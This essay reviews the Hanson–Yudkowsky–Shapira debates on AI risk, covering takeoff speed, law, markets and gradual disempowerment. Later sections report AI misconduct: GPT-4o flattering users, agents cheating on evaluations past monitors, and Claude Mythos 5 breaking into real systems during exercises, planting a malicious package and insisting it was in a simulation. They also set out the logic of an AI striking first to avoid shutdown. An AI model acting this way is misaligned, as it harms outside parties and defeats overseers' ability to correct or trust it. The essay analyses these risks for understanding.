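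The size of the advance, the secrecy and the owners' failure to notice still keep the figure low. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* offered Hanson some support on the first point, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. The commenter took the book to show that humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly by passing on knowledge better, without a sudden leap in how their brains think. That reading weakens the case for expecting a single design to produce a huge advance.

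Whether a 3.6 percent risk is small depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it. Hanson accused worriers of using any tiny risk to justify large cuts in AI progress. He feared that regulation would stop progress for good, as he thinks it kept most of nuclear power's potential from being realized. Shapira replied that people usually worry about a risk of at least 5 percent, and recalled a survey in which over a third of people in the field put the risk at that level.

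### What Mowshowitz answered

In April 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that he was holding off replying to various posts by Hanson until he worked out how to engage productively, ideally in conversation. He did answer one remark. After polling showed that Americans supported a pause in AI development, Hanson said he was thankful for elites who often ignore public opinion. Mowshowitz replied that this made Hanson the doomer, because Hanson believed ordinary law would destroy most of the future's value unless somebody overrode the public.

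In the same post, Mowshowitz made an argument against the economist Alex Tabarrok that also applies directly to lawful capitalism. He thought people were considering only an alien superintelligence that suddenly destroys the world or a tool that people misuse, and overlooking AIs that are smarter, faster and cheaper than people. Even if makers could align AIs at almost no cost, he wrote, competing humans would set them loose with various agendas, and the AIs would gain control of the future. This argument doesn't require a foom, so Hanson's 1 percent estimate doesn't answer it. Hanson largely accepts the prediction, but he disagrees about what happens to people after they lose control, and his view depends on the law continuing to hold.

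### Is the fear a prejudice?

Hanson also thinks so many people disagree with him because they are "othering" AIs, which means marking AIs out as a group to treat with suspicion or hostility. He opened the Quillette essay with this accusation. He wrote that people have usually done better by trading with those they feared than by trying to control or isolate them. Elsewhere he called "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for othering.

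He also cited an exercise in which the researchers Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock had subject experts and skilled forecasters discuss four dangers at length. The two groups stayed far apart only on AI, and Hanson thought the best single explanation was that some people "other" the AIs more. One of his blog readers suggested instead that the other three dangers (nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide) come with facts that can force people to agree. Both explanations fit the result. Even if Hanson's is correct, we can't tell from it which group had the odds wrong.

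Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the charge of prejudice seriously. He points out that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind what a mind is made of. Some differences are also good reasons for fear. If Bob differs from you in liking murder, you should worry about Bob getting power. So the charge holds only if AIs are no more dangerous than the humans who would otherwise inherit the future. Hanson argues for this because he expects AIs to resemble us more, and future humans to resemble us less, than his opponents think.

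Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. Hanson says that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and social change and very little through reasoning, and that they would keep changing without AI. If Aristotle could have heard the arguments against slavery and been persuaded, he would be glad he hadn't fixed our values in advance. But on Hanson's account, he might understand us perfectly and still be horrified, and we should expect to feel the same about our descendants. Carlsmith observes that anyone who accepts this and cares how the future goes has a reason to want more control over it, though he shares Hanson's discomfort with that conclusion. Still, if human drift is as bad as Hanson says, it is a second thing to worry about and doesn't make AI drift safe.

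It also has no bearing on whether AIs would kill anyone. On that question, Hanson relies on the claims that makers will design AIs to think roughly like people so that they fit into human jobs, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from fitting into the economy to having humanlike values. He also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that the penalties protecting humans will still work once AIs hold most of the hard power, meaning the ability to win by force. Carlsmith is pointing out a gap in Hanson's argument and doesn't try to show that the penalties would fail. Armstrong found the same gap in 2019, and the Quillette essay doesn't fill it.

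A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson, arguing that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but have never tried, because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a group. The commenter added that AIs might be equally divided, and that future conflicts might set some AIs and humans against other AIs and humans. Another reader replied that people could fare just as badly even if AIs never formed a single coalition.

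The comparison with clever people is useful but limited. Clever people would lose a great deal in such a war because they have parents, children and customers who aren't especially clever. An AI that worked for human owners and sold to human buyers might have similar reasons to side with humans, but one that traded almost entirely with other AIs would have far fewer.

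## Podcasts and live debates from 2023, and the evidence since

Hanania wanted Hanson and Yudkowsky to debate on his podcast in March 2023, but Yudkowsky didn't reply, so Hanania argued the case for alarm about AI himself. He kept asking why software couldn't do things that Walmart can't, which led Hanson to explain his comparison between AIs and firms more fully than he does in his essays.

Hanson answered that Walmart is already far more capable than any one person, has goals and can work on improving itself, yet it improves slowly. Extra thinking power doesn't speed this up much, since a firm with 100,000 employees doesn't grow 100,000 times faster. Investors also keep moving money to wherever improvement is cheapest, until a dollar earns about the same everywhere. So he thought a fund that bought only the smartest companies would do no better than other funds.

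Hanson also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that an AI could increase. In *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 parody that Hanania read aloud, somebody discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself and the theory, and soon rules the world. The parody's point is that having a word for what we want more of doesn't mean there is one thing to adjust. Hanson took a related argument from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who observed that most useful knowledge is specific. Running a coal plant takes some thermodynamics, but also knowing where the pipes come in and who works when. This is a good argument against the idea of an AI reasoning its way to power alone in a basement. It is weaker against AIs trained on huge amounts of text, which learn many specifics at once, though probably not details like the layout of a particular plant.

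The most useful example in the conversation is a housekeeper who gets brief instructions and learns from your corrections until she can guess what you want. Hanson agreed that things would be very different if you had to write all her instructions in advance and noticed misunderstandings only when it was too late, which he said is what people fear from rapid AI growth. So he and his critics agree about what would make AI values dangerous, but disagree about whether AI developers will have the chance to correct their mistakes.

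In April 2023 Hanson answered Yudkowsky on another podcast. According to Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), he considered a civil war among several AIs more likely than rule by a single superintelligence, and the hosts raised the possibility that people would end up as pets. Rivalry may stop any one AI from taking everything, but people would still need the warring sides to keep respecting human property, and governments often stop respecting property during wars.

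No usable transcript or account of Hanson's 2023 debate with Ronny Fernandez was found, so this section leaves out their arguments about how training shapes AI values.

### The debate with Shapira

When Hanson and Shapira debated in July 2024, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1 percent and Shapira put it near 50 percent. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* shows that much of that gap comes from a disagreement about why humans are so much more powerful than other apes.

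Hanson credited culture, meaning the ability to watch others, work out what is worth copying and copy it successfully. Shapira, who credited the individual brain, didn't see how an ape that was very good at copying physicists could come up with relativity. He also pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached human-level chess from the rules alone. If Hanson is right, power builds up across a whole society and one project can't gain most of it, but if Shapira is right, a better algorithm might be enough for one project to do so.

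Shapira later thought of an argument that works even on Hanson's view. Hanson had said that the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention. But the parts of one giant AI could share a discovery in under a millisecond, which would remove the delay in spreading it. This is a good reason to expect AIs to improve quickly, but a weaker reason to expect one of them to get far ahead of the others, since rivals could also learn fast from whatever they managed to see or steal.

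Hanson also argued during the debate that no region or group outpaces the global economy for long, because each grows mainly by trading with the others. Shapira objected afterwards that this applies only to humans, since apes haven't grown along with the human economy and horses dropped out of it once people stopped needing them for transport.

They also disagreed about what a warning would look like. Hanson said he would worry if AI started taking over job tasks at a clearly faster rate, which should also raise revenue for the companies selling the automation. He would then look closely at where this was happening. He expected any acceleration to take perhaps five years rather than a weekend, and he thought people might still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100.

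Shapira compared this to a species of tiger that notices the industrial revolution. By then the tigers have a few decades left, but they would need hundreds of thousands of years to adapt genetically. Hanson replied that tigers had no way to monitor threats or coordinate against them, whereas people have organisations that watch for cyberattacks and report crimes. This is a fair answer, because institutions can react faster than genes.

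Even so, job data would give late warning of the danger Shapira had in mind. A company can have a very capable AI for some time before other firms reorganise their work around it, and the AI could misbehave inside its maker's computers before it has taken anyone's job. Hanson's indicator is better suited to detecting the danger he takes more seriously, that most people suddenly lose their ability to earn a living.

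Hanson again defended his low estimate by listing conditions that would all have to hold for things to go wrong. Shapira counted seven, including that no other AI notices and opposes the power grab. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by splitting it into many conditions. Hanson asked him to name an underlying event that would make the conditions occur together. Shapira later wrote that if an AI has already grown enormously and has bad goals, monitoring has probably failed at some point.

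That is right, but it doesn't get him to 50 percent. If three of the seven rise to 90 percent because of the others, the chance of all seven is only about 4.6 percent. It gets close to 50 percent only if each of the seven is about 90 percent likely, including the enormous growth itself. So the two mostly disagreed about the growth, whatever they said about the rest of the list.

### Advisers, corporations and Poland

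In Shapira's failure scenario, a business asks a future chatbot how to make more money. The chatbot supplies a program, somebody runs it, and it turns out to have plans of its own that nobody can stop. Hanson compared this to hiring consultants, who also give bad advice. He said some projects would fail, but everybody else would have AIs protecting them. When Shapira imagined one AI manipulating the whole internet to get energy for its project, Hanson said that might work if it were the only AI, but not among billions at similar levels.

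Hanson also returned to his point that corporations outclass their customers and try to trick them all the time, and asked why competition shouldn't restrain AIs just as well as it restrains corporations. Shapira answered that a corporation attempting a coup would be limited by the number and intelligence of its human employees. This is a real difference, and employees can also refuse, leak or go to the police. A company staffed by copies of one AI would lose that protection unless someone had trained the copies to provide it.

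The short exchange about law was informative, although Shapira later called it pointless because he thought everything depended on whether AIs would be vastly more intelligent than people. Shapira had asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that law can change suddenly. He said a week's visit to Germany might have been safe even in 1935, but anyone moving somewhere to retire would need a longer forecast. In 2009 Hanson had compared life among much more capable robots to retirement, so people in that situation would need the longer forecast.

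He then said that one of the biggest risks is that people will treat AIs as a separate category and build separate legal, financial and political systems for them. AIs that shared courts, banks and employers with people would have more ties to them and more to lose from attacking them. But Germany's Jews had shared all of these with their neighbours for generations, and the state excluded them within a few years. Shared institutions probably make such exclusion rarer, but they didn't prevent it in Germany, even though the people doing the excluding were no more intelligent than the people they excluded.

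### What Hanson says in 2026

In *Robin Hanson*, a 2026 interview by Info-Tech, Hanson is blunter about the long-run outcome than he was in 2008. He calls it a robust prediction that AIs will eventually run the world, with everyone else at their mercy, and says he conceded as much to Yudkowsky at the time. He still doubts that one machine will suddenly gain that power, and expects gradual changes that people can adapt to.

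Hanson now estimates what share of people joined earlier transitions. He thinks perhaps a tenth of early humans were part of the group that took off. When farming spread to a new area, he thinks roughly half the farmers were newcomers and half were locals who took it up. Industry eventually drew in most of the world. He uses these figures to argue that AI is unlikely to benefit just a handful of people. But he also says that subsistence farmers who couldn't keep up with industry were left behind, and that people today should worry about being pushed aside in the same way. This is close to Shapira's point about horses.

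Hanson advises people to own a little of everything, so that they will own some of whatever grows. Landowners could have protected themselves during the industrial revolution by buying shares in factories, but many lost out because they held on to rural land. He also wants someone to set up insurance against mass job loss as soon as possible, even though he doesn't think the current burst of AI progress is the last one. The advice to own assets is sensible for anyone with savings, but it depends completely on AIs continuing to respect people's ownership of shares.

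Hanson has also come to describe AIs as humanity's descendants. He thinks evolution made people suspicious of rivals, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones, and that AI risk proponents wrongly treat AIs as rivals. He says our ancestors might be appalled that we abandoned their gods, but we still consider them our ancestors. This may change how people feel about handing over the world to AIs, but it has no bearing on whether AIs will let them keep their pensions.

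Hanson worries that human culture is decaying in areas not run for profit, such as government and fertility, and he also thinks AIs might avoid this if capitalism ran their whole world. But the market would then select AI values for profitability, and if AIs did most of the buying, they would mostly decide what was profitable. Hanson originally argued that human customers would choose, but it isn't obvious why they would still have much say in such an economy.

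Hanson is also relaxed about concentration in the AI industry, which he compares to the days of Standard Oil and General Motors. He doesn't think those were so bad. That may be true of prices, but his lack of concern about concentration fits poorly with his claim that people could survive a revolt inside any one AI venture.

Info-Tech recorded Hanson as saying that not much is going wrong with AI and that people are making up problems to complain about. He argues that regulation works best when something concrete has gone wrong repeatedly and officials can track whether it happens less. That standard is reasonable, and there is now some evidence to apply it to, though all of it concerns present systems, which are much weaker than the ones he and his critics argue about.

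### Do customers choose good behaviour?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained publicly. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

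Hanson can point out that the maker quickly withdrew the flattering version after customers objected, without any regulator getting involved. His critics can point out that customers' approval had helped to cause the problem. Both are right, because the same user can reward flattery when rating one pleasant answer and want it gone after reading about absurd examples in the news. Market pressure worked here because the flattery was so obvious that people posted examples of it. A subtler version might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

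Other faults are much harder for buyers to see. An agent that cheats well at a task delivers what looks like finished work, so the buyer has no reason to complain or switch. Even specialists can miss the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

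### Do makers notice in time?

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that the company runs before releasing a model. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error by an outside partner had left the connection open.

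Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

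Anthropic was slow to find these incidents. On 30 July it reported three after reviewing 141,006 runs. The review had missed some runs with internet access, and in August staff came across a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Hanson's supporters could read this as the system working, with ordinary, fixable faults in a product found before they did much harm. The company told the victims and the public, and brought in outsiders to investigate. It also built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that the models never hid what they had done,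 worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

His critics would first point out that the bad behaviour happened during tests meant to reveal it, and that those tests still gave no warning of anything this severe. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, and it later decided it had put too much trust in what Claude said it believed. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Another model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most replays, so the stop was probably luck. Thirty percent is also still a lot. A faulty setup was not always to blame, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately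 given internet access and again took unauthorised actions.

The evidence favors the critics on whether harms are noticed quickly and Hanson on whether they are survivable. A seven-month delay is tolerable when the harm is a break-in, but it would be much less tolerable in the economy Hanson forecasts, which could double three or more times in that period. The incidents also seem to meet his own standard for regulation, since they are concrete, repeated and countable.

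The organisations that Claude broke into had no part in the exercise. If they weren't Anthropic's customers, they couldn't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Even Hanson relies on the law to deal with harm to strangers.

### Would AIs and people keep the peace?

In their Virginia Law Review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein try to work out how law could restrain AIs that nobody has managed to align. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People who discover that an AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to strike first, and people can predict that.

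They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI with these rights can earn by trading with people, and it loses those future earnings if it attacks them. They argue that a rule against treating AIs cruelly would do little to prevent attacks, because it gives an AI nothing to lose by fighting.

An AI's financial incentive to keep the peace depends heavily on how much it earns by trading with people. Suppose it could gain $100 billion by seizing human property, after the cost of the fight, and trade earns it $10 billion a year. Ignoring interest, peace is more profitable if it lasts more than ten years. If automation cuts the trade earnings to $1 billion a year, peace would have to last more than a century to be more profitable.

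Hanson expects AIs to spare even useless people, because robbing them would frighten other AIs. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires people to be worth trading with, so Yudkowsky's 2008 objection about the overheads of trading with slow partners is a bigger problem for them than for Hanson. Their proposal may be most useful in the early years, when AIs still need people for many things and there is time for a habit of peaceful dealing to form.

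In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers, so both have to offer something in return. The paper's worry is that as AIs take over these roles, institutions will lose that reason to look after people, even if no AI ever revolts. These losses can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer need human workers use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

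Hanson's argument about precedent gives some reason to think AIs wouldn't openly seize human property, because every AI would notice. The argument is much weaker against a long series of lawful changes to taxes, inflation or land prices that each cost humans a little and leave the AIs' own property alone.
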